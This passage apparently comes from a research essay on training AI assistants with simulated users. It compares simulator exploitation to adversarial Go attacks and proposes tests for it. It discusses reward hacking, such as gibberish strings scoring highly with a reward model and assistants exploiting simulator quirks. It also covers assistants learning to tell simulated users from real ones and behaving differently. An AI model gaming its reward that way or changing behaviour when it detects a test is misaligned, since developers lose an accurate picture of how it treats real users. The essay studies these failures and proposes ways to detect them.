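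| Reword the assistant's messages before the simulator reads them | Little change | Little change | Score falls if the exploit depends on wording |

Rewording the simulator's messages makes the partner look different without changing the task. It corresponds to using the random and motionless robots, which were unfamiliar to the victims but usually lost to them. Researchers would need to check that the rewording preserves the meaning, perhaps by giving the same messages to an assistant that has had no exposure to either version.

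Zhang, Huo and colleagues ran a control of this kind on a leading reward model in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026). The model gave answers from GPT-5 an average score of 17.5 and random gibberish −3.4. After reinforcement learning, two versions of an attack produced gibberish that scored 33.6 and 43.8. The high scores therefore came from particular strings that training had found, not from strange text in general. The researchers had switched off the KL penalty and scrambled the attacker's words, so ordinary training may never reach such strings.

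In Go, the adversary beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, which is the reason for comparing a simulator-trained assistant with a broadly skilled one. An assistant that exploits its simulator should likewise score unusually high with that simulator and low elsewhere. Suh and colleagues' role-play-trained assistant had no such advantage with its own simulator, so narrow skill explains its result more simply. The same comparison for the *LOGIGEN* agents would require a missing result, which is how well the agent trained with a varied customer does with the predictable one.

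Rewording the assistant's messages resembles masking the robot runner's view of its opponent, since it removes the signal that may be causing the mistake. If the score falls, researchers should try the same rewording on an untrained assistant's messages, in case it just makes every message less clear. The test will miss exploits that depend on content, such as asking a simulated user for the answer.

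For those, the formula for $g$ suggests a test that takes more work. Researchers could stop a simulated conversation at a particular turn, ask a real person to write the next message, and measure how often the assistant succeeds with real people from there. They would then repeat the measurement with the simulator's message in place of the real person's, again continuing with real people. A much higher success rate after the simulator's message would show that the simulator makes success too easy at that turn. To show that training exploited this, they would have to repeat the test during training and find that the assistant reached such turns more often as its score rose.

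### Flaws that simulators share

All of these comparisons require a test partner that doesn't make the same mistakes as the training partner. In Go, other programs shared KataGo's weakness, but the cyclic adversary rarely beat them, and only a human who had studied the adversary's method exposed the weakness fully.

Simulated users may share flaws more directly, because most come from language models that developers have trained to be helpful. *OdysSim* (2026) finds that some of the models with the most training as assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are among the least realistic simulated customers, and links this to their agreeable manner. *MIMESIS* warns that even simulators from different model families may share biases.

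Suppose a trick has a 30% chance of working on any one simulator. If nine simulators were independent, the chance of it working on all nine would be about 1 in 50,000. If all nine inherit the same agreeableness and always react alike, the chance is still 30%. A large test panel is therefore useful only as far as its members fail in different ways. It should include simulators that are rule-based or trained on human messages, and some real people.

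Developers could also copy what happened in Go by having a person read the trained assistant's conversations, work out what it seems to be doing, and try the idea on other simulators. This could reveal a shared weakness that the assistant's own wording is too specialised to trigger in them.

### Telling simulated users from real ones

A policy may also behave differently depending on whether its user seems real. Training on simulated users rewards only what the assistant does in conversations with them. If those conversations are easy to recognise, the assistant can learn a habit that is tied to the simulator's style and never appears with people. Its training score would then rise without changing how it treats real users, who would gain nothing from the training, though the exploit would not harm them.

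*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that this could happen when a model trains in many environments whose simulated users expect different things. The easiest solution may be for the model to recognise each environment and learn what works there. The essay says there is no direct evidence that simulators are as inconsistent as this argument requires.

Current simulators do leave clues that they are not real users. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) finds that rewarding a simulator for matching the content of real replies doesn't necessarily make it harder to tell from a real user. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains a simulator to fool a second model that tries to tell simulated conversations from real ones. When the second model stayed fixed, the simulator overoptimised against it, learning to exploit it and becoming easier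 to recognise. Retraining the second model during training prevented this and narrowed the gap with real conversations, but did not close it.

An assistant may not use clues even when they exist. Williams and colleagues' therapy assistant learned to treat two kinds of user differently, but each kind rewarded different behaviour. An assistant trained with only one simulator has no such incentive to tell users apart. Several simulators with different quirks would give it one, so the variety that *LOGIGEN* recommends could also teach an assistant to tell them apart.

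One way to test for this is to replace the simulated user's latest message with a real person's message that makes the same request, while keeping the task and the earlier conversation the same. If the assistant then changes its approach, it is reacting to who seems to be writing.
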